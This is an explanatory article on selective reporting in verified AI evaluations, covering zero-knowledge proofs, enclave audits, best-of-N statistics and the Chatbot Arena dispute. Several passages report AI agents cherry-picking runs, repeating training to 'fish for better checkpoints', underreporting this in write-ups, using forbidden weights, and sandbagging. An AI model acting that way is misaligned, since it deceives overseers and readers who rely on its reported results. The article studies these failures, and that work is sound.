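# Selective reporting among verified AI evaluation runs, and preregistered evaluation commitments

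## What a verified evaluation run proves

An AI evaluation tests an AI model using a set of questions or tasks, a way of putting them to the model, and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish the scores as evidence of what a model can do and how safe it is. Outsiders often cannot repeat the test because the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds) secret. Cryptographers and hardware makers have therefore built ways to attach evidence to a score, so that anyone can check that a particular model obtained it. A run whose score has such evidence is called a verified run. This evidence does not prevent a developer from making many genuine runs, verifying the one with the best result and leaving the rest unreported. Choosing which true results to show according to how they came out is called selective reporting.

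An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model under one configuration, ending in a result or an abort. The configuration is everything that can affect the score besides the model and the test items, such as the prompt wording, the sampling settings, the tools, the number of attempts, and the grader (the program or model that marks the answers). Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so a run also has a seed, the number that fixes those random choices. The same model can answer the same question differently with a different seed.

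### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of evidence

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the file. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model as its fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed exactly that message.

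A developer could sign the statement "the model with this hash scored 74% on this test". The signature would show who made the statement but not whether it is true. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving the replies of commercial AI services, Song (2026) rejects signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

With a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an outsider relies on the chip maker's word instead of the developer's. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside. The chip holds a signing key that cannot leave it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs that hash, together with any data the software hands over, such as a model's hash or a score. The signed statement is called an attestation. An outsider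 compares the software's hash with the fingerprint of published source code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes this check for services that use the same hardware to keep users' prompts private. All of this depends on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel leaks, as Song points out. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection offered by the confidential-computing mode of its H100 AI chip. That exclusion matters for evaluations because the developer, which has an interest in the score, may also have the machine in its own building.

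Zero-knowledge proofs need no special chip. The developer runs the model, then uses a record of the calculation to produce a file that anyone can check with a public program. The developer cannot feasibly produce a file that passes without weights that match the published hash and give the stated output. The file reveals nothing else about those weights. The evaluation literature mostly uses zkSNARKs, a family of short zero-knowledge proofs that can be checked without exchanging messages with the developer.

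### A zero-knowledge proof of a benchmark score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general demonstration of a proved test score. In its setup, a provider has a model *f* with secret weights *W*, and a test with questions *x* and known answers *y*. For each question, the provider publishes the output *f*(*x*, *W*), a proof, and the weight hash *H*(*W*). Anyone can then check that the provider knows some set of weights that gives the published score on this test.

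The provider first converts the model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic constraints that a correct calculation must satisfy, and derives a proving key and a verification key from it. It then runs the test as usual and keeps the inputs and outputs. Next, it generates a proof for each question, keeping the weights secret and the question public, and bundles the proofs into an attestation of the whole result. Once the model is in service, a user who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash as the tested model's produce that reply.

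The hash ties the score to the model's weights, the verification key ties it to the model's code, and the public inputs tie it to the test items. If the outputs are published, the grading can stay outside the proof, since anyone can compare them with the right answers. A provider that wants to hide the outputs has to prove the grading too, in a second circuit that reveals only the accuracy.

The challenge step works because running and proving can happen at different times, an arrangement that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". Storing what a proof will need adds almost no overhead to the run, so the provider can answer at once and prove seconds or minutes later, or only if somebody asks. They concede that this slightly weakens the guarantee about deployed models, because a late proof shows that the provider has a model able to produce the output, but not that this model served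 the original reply. For benchmarks, the delay also lets the provider see every score before generating any proof, and then choose which run to prove.

Proving was very slow in 2024. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to generate one proof for nanoGPT, a small language model, and 2.69 seconds to check it. Their version of the model had about 250,000 parameters (individual weights). Their method needs a separate proof for every token, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days of computing, though several machines could have shared the work.

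### What proofs of large models cost in 2026

Proving has since become fast enough for models of commercial size. zkLLM, a 2024 prover built for language models, takes 388.3 seconds on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A provider using it commits to a model once and then proves each response. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic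 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The same month, Solberg (2026) described in *Sable* a prover for openly published models that covers long replies in full.

| Model | Parameters | One proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 250 thousand | one token | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | South and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | one inference | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
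| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | a 1,024-token window | about 9 s, averaged over a batch | 17 s | Pogorelec |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s | 19 s | Solberg |

The hardware differs from row to row, so the table gives orders of magnitude rather than a ranking. Proving a run still takes far more GPU time than the run itself. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary service, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times. The dollar cost is now small. Solberg puts it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so a test of a thousand such requests would cost about $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU.

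The systems differ in how much of a run they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the window. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, notes that it does not check random sampling at all. Sable proves every token of a reply, including the sampling, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and around 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Song's design keeps weights secret and allows random sampling, but it checks only a sample of the computation. At its default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be tolerable when the concern is that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but not for a multiple-choice test, where one token is the whole answer. None of the three systems yet proves every sampled token of a long answer from a secret model.

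Proof systems like Sable and FlashProve work with integers, while commercial models run in floating-point arithmetic, so the developer has to build an integer version of the model and prove that one. The proved score belongs to the integer version, and someone has to show separately how close it is to the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, the integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

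### An audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses secure hardware to run audits among parties who do not trust one another. The model provider wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor, who has agreed the test with a regulator, wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Users want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed. A cloud company owns the machine. All of them have to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon Web Services.

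The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a new encryption key pair, and publishes an attestation covering the image and the public key. After checking the attestation, the provider encrypts the model to that key, and the auditor encrypts the audit code and dataset to it. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, and produces one aggregate result. It hashes the model and the audit material, publishes the result with a signed attestation to a transparency log (a public append-only record), and shuts down. Later, a user can send prompts to an enclave that starts only if the loaded model's hash matches the audited one, and that signs each reply together with the audit result.

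The paper describes the attestation as binding the result to the hashes of the model, code and data. In its pseudocode, however, the signing call takes only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would prove that this audit was run on this model but leave the score unsigned, so the signed message needs to include the result.

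The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on CPUs because its enclaves could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that 100,000 tokens cost 5.80 dollars in the enclave, 2.61 dollars on the same number of CPU cores without it, and 0.12 dollars on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the CPU without the enclave to the GPU and omits the enclave's additional factor of 2.2. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times once enclaves can use GPUs with confidential-computing support.

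Schnabl and colleagues chose the temperature and other sampling settings for their prototype "through local experimentation", and they acknowledge that such choices can affect scores. This wasn't improper, because they only wanted to show that the protocol works. But no attestation includes the trial runs they used to choose those settings, and a developer with more at stake could tune settings in the same way.

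### One run or fifty

Write *S*(*M*, *D*, *c*, *r*) for the score of model *M* on test *D* under configuration *c* with seed *r*. Either kind of evidence, if its assumptions hold, establishes a statement of this form:

there is a run, with some *c* and *r*, for which *S*(*M*, *D*, *c*, *r*) = *s*.

Depending on the system, *c* and *r* may be public, or fixed inside code that outsiders see only as a hash. In both cases, the statement means only that at least one such run exists. A reader of a benchmark table usually wants the typical score, which is the average of *S* over the seeds. A careful reader may want the full list of runs that the developer made on *D*, with their results. Neither can be inferred from the existence of one run.

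Suppose two developers hold the same model and use the same test and code, and each publishes a verified score of 74%. Developer A ran the test once. Developer B ran it fifty times with fifty seeds, got scores between 66% and 74%, and generated a proof for the highest. The checking program takes the weight hash, test, score and proof from each developer and accepts both results, because both sets of inputs are valid. More careful checking would not reveal B's other 49 runs, because a zero-knowledge proof by definition carries no information beyond the truth of its statement, and the statement does not include those runs. B has published nothing false, but its score is the highest of fifty draws and will usually be above the model's average, while A's is a single ordinary draw.

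The scatter in this example is plausible. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on 500 multiple-choice questions in three processor set-ups and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attributed the differences to random sampling. If all three had been enclave runs, each could have carried a valid attestation.

If the model runs without randomness and in exact arithmetic, there is no seed to choose, and fifty repetitions give the same score. B can still try fifty prompts, or fifty versions of the model saved at different points in training, each with its own hash. A provider could also pass every check by training a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and then serving that same model, a related problem that South and colleagues warn about.

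Expensive proofs do little to discourage selective reporting, because B pays for only one. If a proof costs 45 times as much as a run, which is in the middle of Solberg's range, A spends 46 units and B spends 95, so fifty tries cost about twice as much as one. With enclaves, the trial runs can take place outside. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, one run in the enclave costs as much as 48 on a GPU. A lucky seed may not produce the same score in the enclave, since floating-point results vary with the hardware and software, but a prompt or temperature that raised the score on the GPU will probably raise it there too. The Attestable Audits design protects against this by letting the auditor keep the questions secret, so that the developer cannot practise on them. The prototype used public benchmarks, so it lacked that protection.

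Song's security analysis treats repeated attempts the way proof designers normally do. It assumes a hostile provider that may abandon and retry proofs at will, and bounds the chance that any of a vast number of attempts gets an invalid response accepted. But Song notes that the design does not protect against a provider "grinding its own server nonce", which means trying one random value after another until the model samples a *valid* response that suits the provider. Sable derives the seed from a number that the client supplies, so the provider cannot choose the seed when the client is someone else. A developer testing its own model is also the client, so it can still choose that number.

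### Whether an enclave rules out cherry-picking

The makers of enclave tools sometimes promise more than this. In *ManaTEE*, a post on TikTok's developer site, Sun and Choi present an open-source framework for evaluating secret models in enclaves. They offer it for a scenario in which everyone involved needs to be confident that the results "weren't faked, modified, or cherry-picked". The model's owner uploads the model to the enclave and agrees on an evaluation script with a partner. The enclave runs the script and signs the results, along with hashes of the model and the script and a nonce, a one-time number meant to show that the result is fresh. The hardware vendor's signature on the attestation report confirms that this happened in a genuine enclave.

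If the hardware is secure, the claim is right about faking and modification, because the owner cannot invent a score, swap the model partway through or edit the output afterwards. It is also right about cherry-picking within a run. If the agreed script puts every question to the model and computes the score over all of them, the owner cannot drop the questions that went badly. These protections are useful to a partner who mainly fears falsified results.

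The procedure Sun and Choi describe doesn't count executions, so the owner can still cherry-pick between runs. The owner can run the agreed script ten times, collect ten genuine attestations and send only one. The owner can also vary any settings the script leaves open. A public log of attestations would help only with the runs that reach it, since whoever operates the machine can stop a run before it publishes.

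The nonce could limit selective reporting. If the partner picks a fresh number and accepts only a result that carries it, the owner cannot submit an earlier result and has only until the deadline to make new attempts. The post is unclear on whether ManaTEE works this way. It lists the nonce as a separate item, but then explains that the attestation field named for it, *eat_nonce*, holds a hash of the model. That hash is the same in every run of the model, so the partner could not use it to tell the first attempt from the tenth.

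## What selective reporting is, and what it is not

Suppose a developer makes *n* runs, with true results *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, and could publish any of them. These are the candidate runs. The developer reports selectively if its rule for deciding which results to show and when to stop making runs, written down or not, depends on the results. One test is whether the developer would have picked a different run, or made more runs, if the scores had come out differently.

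By this definition, a report can leave out runs without being selective. If a developer makes fifty runs and always publishes the first, the published score is no more likely to be high than any other run's. Outsiders who see only that score cannot tell whether it was the first of the fifty or the highest. Intent doesn't matter either, because a researcher who publishes the best run in the sincere belief that the setup finally worked inflates the score as much as one who wants to deceive.

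The developer can also state its rule for choosing which score to report. Describing a score as "the highest of fifty runs" is accurate, and readers won't mistake the score for an average. Selective reporting misleads when the developer presents the highest score as if it were typical.

### What a developer can choose

The simplest form of selective reporting is choosing between repeats of the same run. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous replies to their own prompt. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that could enter both copies and publish only the higher score would gain 17 points by luck. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer can do the same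 by running the model with different random seeds and reporting the best score.

Prompts and other settings offer more room for selective reporting. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists dozens of choices open to researchers, including rewording a prompt until the expected result appears and repeating failed queries only when the repeats help. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited AI agents assigned to improve a small language model. Their audit rules cover an agent that tests one model at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's replies are) and reports only the highest score.

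A developer can also choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during or after training. Kimi Agent Swarm, a system in the same audit, blended its own trained model with an official one in several proportions, tested the blends on a medical benchmark, and submitted the one with 20% of the official model. Du and colleagues classed this as a violation because the task did not allow the official model's weights. Even if the task had allowed them, the submitted score would still have been the best of several.

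Choices about the test itself are harder to classify. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write the paper without human help. Both sometimes tested on only a sample of the dataset they were given and didn't disclose this in the paper. Both also chose metrics arbitrarily. They sometimes replaced the metric the user had requested, and the order in which the task listed the metrics affected their choice. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems chose metrics because the results looked better. A developer could do this deliberately, by computing accuracy, win rate and pass@k (whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) and reporting only whichever looked best. It could also set a threshold after seeing the result, for example by putting the alarm level on a test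 of dangerous skills at 50% once a model has scored 48%.

To study the choice of whole benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked each system to pick four. They listed an invented "best score so far" beside each dataset, with higher scores for the easier ones. The systems tended to pick datasets with high listed scores, or the first few on the list. This made their test easier, but it was not selective reporting in the strict sense, because they chose before running any experiment. A developer that ran all 20 and published only the best four results would be reporting selectively.

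Choosing when to stop a test can also bias the result. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, voting on an unreleased model continues until the model has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the provider withdraws it. Arena shares the results only once there are enough votes, so withdrawing early gains a provider little. But a developer running its own test can watch the running average and stop when it is high. The average will then be too high even if the developer publishes every run.

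Finally, a developer can choose whether to publish a result. Arena privately shares an unreleased model's results with its provider, then removes the model from the site. If the provider never releases that version, the public doesn't see the score. A developer could also run ten hazard tests and leave the two most worrying results out of its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

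A valid proof of the published run exposes some of these choices in part, and most of them not at all:

| What the developer chooses | What a valid proof of the published run shows |
|---|---|
| Seed | That some seed gave this score. It rules out a choice of seed only if an outsider set the seed. |
| Prompt and settings | The configuration used, if the developer makes it public, but not the ones it tried first |
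| Checkpoint | The hash of the tested weights, but not how many other checkpoints the developer tested |
| Test items | Which items went into the score, so a reader with the full test can spot missing ones |
| Metric or pass mark | The model's outputs, if public, from which a reader can compute other metrics |
| Benchmark | Nothing about other benchmarks |
| Stopping time | The length of this run, but not the reason for ending it there |
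| Whether to publish | Nothing, because an unpublished run has no published proof |

### Fabrication, leaked tests, sandbagging and debugging

Fabrication means reporting a number that no run produced. People easily confuse it with attaching a real number to the wrong run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures.

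A proof of the run exposes both invented and misattributed scores. An invented score has no valid proof, and a misattributed one comes with hashes that do not match the model and test named in the report. A selected score passes both checks because it is real and comes from the run the developer names.

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. A valid proof does not reveal this, since the model did give those answers. Publishing every run would not reveal it either, because all the scores would be too high. Finding the problem requires testing the model on questions that its developer could not have trained it on.

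Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, presents the same difficulty in reverse, because the proof certifies a low score that the model really did produce. If the model holds back in every run, even the complete list of runs will look consistent and harmless. A developer who reports selectively leaves out evidence that the candidate runs contain, but sandbagging keeps the evidence from ever reaching the results, so an evaluator has to look for it by other means, such as training the model further or examining its internals.

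Honest debugging is closest to selective reporting because it also discards runs. A server may time out halfway through a test, or a grader may mark "1,000" wrong because it expected "1000". Du and colleagues allow a repair if the developer confirms the bug, freezes the fix and then retests every method. They allow repeats after technical failures if the original items stay in the test and the developer accounts for all results. Their scheme also has a label for cases where an auditor cannot tell whether a change was a necessary repair or an attempt to raise the score.

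Selective bug fixing is probably common, because people look harder for bugs after a disappointing result. If a developer fixes every bug that lowers the score and never looks for those that raise it, each repair can be correct and the final score will still be too high. A proof of the last run does not show the abandoned runs or why they were abandoned. To judge the repairs, an outsider needs the earlier results and an explanation recorded at the time.

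### When a low score is the favourable one

Developers want high scores on tests of usefulness, but they usually want low scores on tests of dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a high score may delay a release or require costly safeguards. The developer in the earlier example, whose fifty runs scored between 66% and 74%, would publish the 74% if the test measured coding skill and the 66% if it measured hacking skill.

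A developer that wants a low score can get one more easily by putting little work into the test. Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows what it can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, and the developer can truthfully report that the model did not complete the task. With twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Better tools or a better prompt could raise that chance further. Weak elicitation is thus the opposite of cherry-picking, in which a developer makes many attempts and shows the best.

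Weak elicitation also does not require the developer to hide anything. If it made one run and published it, a complete list of runs would contain only that run. Under the strict definition, this is selective reporting if the developer would have kept going after a different result. If it never planned to try harder, the report is complete but the test was too weak.

As the previous section explained, a verified score establishes that at least one run had that result. One verified success is therefore nearly enough to show that a model can do a hard task, however many failures came before. To support the claim that a model cannot do the task, a developer needs evidence about all the reasonable ways of trying, which a proof of one failed run cannot provide.

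### When keeping the best result is right

Whether a developer should try many prompts and keep the best depends on what it wants to measure. In the notation of the previous section, there are two quantities that a reader might want:

- what the model can do at most: max over *c* of the average over *r* of *S*(*M*, *D*, *c*, *r*)
- how the model usually behaves: the average over *r* of *S*(*M*, *D*, *c*₀, *r*), where *c*₀ is the configuration that people actually use.

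Searching over prompts and tools is the correct way to measure a model's upper limit, and an evaluator who stops at the first prompt will underestimate it. The upper limit is what matters for most dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can search too. But the same search gives a wrong estimate of the model's usual behaviour. If customers use a chatbot with its standard prompt, a score from the best of fifty prompts does not reflect the performance they get. And if a developer tunes the prompt for its own model but runs a rival's with default settings, the difference in scores reflects tuning effort as well as ability.

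Both expressions average over seeds. A good prompt will probably help again on new questions, which a lucky seed will not do. A developer that takes the highest single score from all its runs therefore counts some luck as ability. It can remove most of this luck by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. If it also states in advance how much tuning it will do, readers can judge how hard it searched.

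The best of several attempts is a fair measure of the performance a user can usually expect, provided the user can recognise the best one. Someone who wants a faster program can ask for ten versions, time them all and keep the quickest. The measure does not suit medical advice, because a patient who receives ten answers has no way to score them. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses such a measure for AI agents on seven machine-learning research tasks. It is called score@k and is the best score in a sample of *k* runs. METR gives *k* alongside the result, so readers know it is the best of that many runs.

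### AI agents that choose among their own runs

AI agents now run experiments and write up the results, which makes it easy to produce many candidate results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, compares the danger to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the threshold for statistical significance. The survey argues that an agent is p-hacking if it tries many tests, metrics or seeds and presents the one that crosses the threshold, whether or not it represents this to itself as p-hacking. Typical systems keep no record of the comparisons the agent discarded.

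Selection can also be part of a system's design. Luo and colleagues studied how two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiments go into a paper. In both, an internal scoring step has access to test set results and favours experiments where these are strong, even when the results on the training or validation data (a separate set meant for making such choices) are weak. This inflates the published score without any intention to deceive.

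The finished papers gave little sign of these problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, including this one. The model was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

A clearer case of deliberate repetition comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the test gave two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. The test compared their methods with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. When they made little progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate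 the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. After excluding the gains from the repeats and allowing for slower training, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% of the human technique's improvement and Fable 5 with none. They leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. Every score in such a write-up could have a valid proof, because the training runs took place and the chosen checkpoints did achieve those scores.

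Not every agent reports selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two projects that ended in complete papers. Seven of eleven people surveyed had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. The researchers then read all the code and the raw exchanges with the model, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents report selectively.

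Nobody has a good estimate of the overall rate of selective reporting. Du and colleagues found at least one violation in 8.2% of the experiments that agents submitted through Claude Code and in 32.9% of those submitted through Codex (both are frameworks for running AI agents). These figures cover twelve kinds of violation, from training on test questions to altering the grader, so they are weak evidence of how common selection is by itself. Du and colleagues require an auditor checking for "repeated-run selection" to have the complete list of trials, with their times, the order of the scores, the selection rule, the mean and the maximum, but a proof of the winning run contains only the maximum.

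### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting by AI companies concerns Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues collected records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample of the site's comparisons between two models from January to March 2025, they found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image tasks brought its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

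Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of many variants breaks an assumption behind Arena's ranking. Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that infers each model's strength from wins and losses in paired contests and assumes that those results are an unbiased sample. If a provider submits *N* variants and keeps the one with the highest estimated rating, that estimate is on average higher than the estimate for a single submission. This happens even if all the variants are equally good, as with the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

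They also tried a more realistic comparison, with two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The paper is less clear about how much a provider can gain in their simulation. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points for twenty. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes that are not ties.

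Arena rejected much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter several variants, subject to capacity. It called the simulation arbitrary because the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary, and Singh and colleagues had chosen that spread. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlap, so their scores do not show a difference in quality.

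That last point is correct, but it does not answer the objection. The copies were identical, so any difference between their scores had to be due to chance, and a provider exploits chance differences when it keeps the higher score. Arena's point about new votes is stronger. If users keep voting on the released model, luck in the early votes affects its score less and less, which cannot happen with a benchmark score that a developer publishes once. For providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

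New votes do not reveal the scores of variants that a provider withdrew. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had already quoted a related complaint from Arena. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered had been customised to please human voters. After the paper appeared, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for the model a provider releases. Willison objected that this does not address the central problem, which is that a company could test dozens of models, release the one with the top score and leave the rest unpublished.

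Arena's stricter policy of April 2026 requires a provider to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ. Matching hashes of the two models' weights could replace the written confirmation, but the public could not learn from either one how many other variants the provider had tried.

The two sides' estimates of the gain partly measure different things. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants differ in true strength, so a provider that picks the top scorer often gets a better model as well as a luckier score. Arena's estimate of 11 points covers the part due to luck, and Arena regards helping providers find their best model as a benefit. Even 11 points can matter when models score close together. In one case, four models fell within the 17-point gap between two copies of the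 same model.

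## How much a developer gains by choosing among runs

The gain from reporting only the best run depends on how many runs the developer makes and how much their results vary. Take a test that a model either passes or fails. If each run passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For numerical scores, suppose that the runs follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of *N* scores lies below a given value only if all *N* scores do, and the probability of that is the single-run probability raised to the power *N*. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives

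expected best score = μ + *a*(*N*) × σ,

where *a*(*N*) is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The first few extra runs bring most of the gain. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses the same formula to estimate how far a developer can raise a score by submitting many variants.

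The formula fits real runs fairly well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve coding-agent set-ups on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems. One set-up averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts that the best of ten runs will be 2.8 points above the average, and the actual best was 2.9 points above. For another set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the formula predicts a gap of 1.5 points, and the actual gap was 1.0. The scores of eleven of the twelve set-ups were consistent with a normal distribution.

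### Spread between runs and spread between questions

A developer that repeats a fixed test keeps the same questions and can exploit only the variation in the model's answers, so the σ in the formula measures only that variation. The standard error that usually accompanies a benchmark score estimates how much the score would vary if the developer also drew new questions of the same kind. For a score *m* on *n* questions, it is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

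Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. The total variance is the sum of data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. If the model solves question *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the random draws for different questions are independent, then

run-to-run variance of the score = (1/*n*²) × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

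Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to this sum.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, of which a model always solves 350, never solves 50, and solves 100 half the time. Its average score is (350 + 50)/500 = 80%. The run-to-run variance is 100 × 0.25/500² = 0.0001, so the standard deviation is 1.0 point. The usual formula for the standard error gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. The best of 20 runs will therefore score about 81.9%, while a calculation using the usual standard error would give 83.3%.

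*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual confidence interval is much too wide for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. These models need more assumptions than a simple average, but they can show where repeating questions would help. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and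 one about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently. If both tasks had the same number of questions, a developer choosing among seeds would gain more on the fallacy task.

Real tests can resemble the 500-question example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run of every problem as an independent observation gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

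A developer gains far more by choosing the best answer to each question than by choosing the best whole run. In the example, taking the best answer to each question from 20 runs would give almost exactly 90%. One of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Choosing the best of five whole runs would have added only about 1.7 points. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a similar pattern: 25.8 points for a random attempt at each task, 32.2 for the attempt with the best score on a separate development test, and 38.0 for the best attempt in hindsight. Verification prevents a developer from combining answers from different runs only if the evidence shows that all the answers came from the same run. A system that proves each answer separately would need to fix the seeds for the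 whole test.

### What different seeds gain

Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores on smaller tests vary more. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 32 programs to speed up and ran two of the agents three times. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models, repeated each benchmark with three seeds. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, but one test of 100 questions had a standard deviation as high as 4.2. The last column of the table applies the formula above to these figures.

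| Test | Run-to-run standard deviation | Expected gain from the best of 20 | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 software problems | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 1.3 to 3.4 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| 32 programs, GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 points | 4.7 points | Liu and colleagues |
| 32 programs, Hy4-Preview | 4.4 points | 8.2 points | Liu and colleagues |
| 100 Arabic questions | up to 4.2 points | up to 7.8 points | *Jais 3* |

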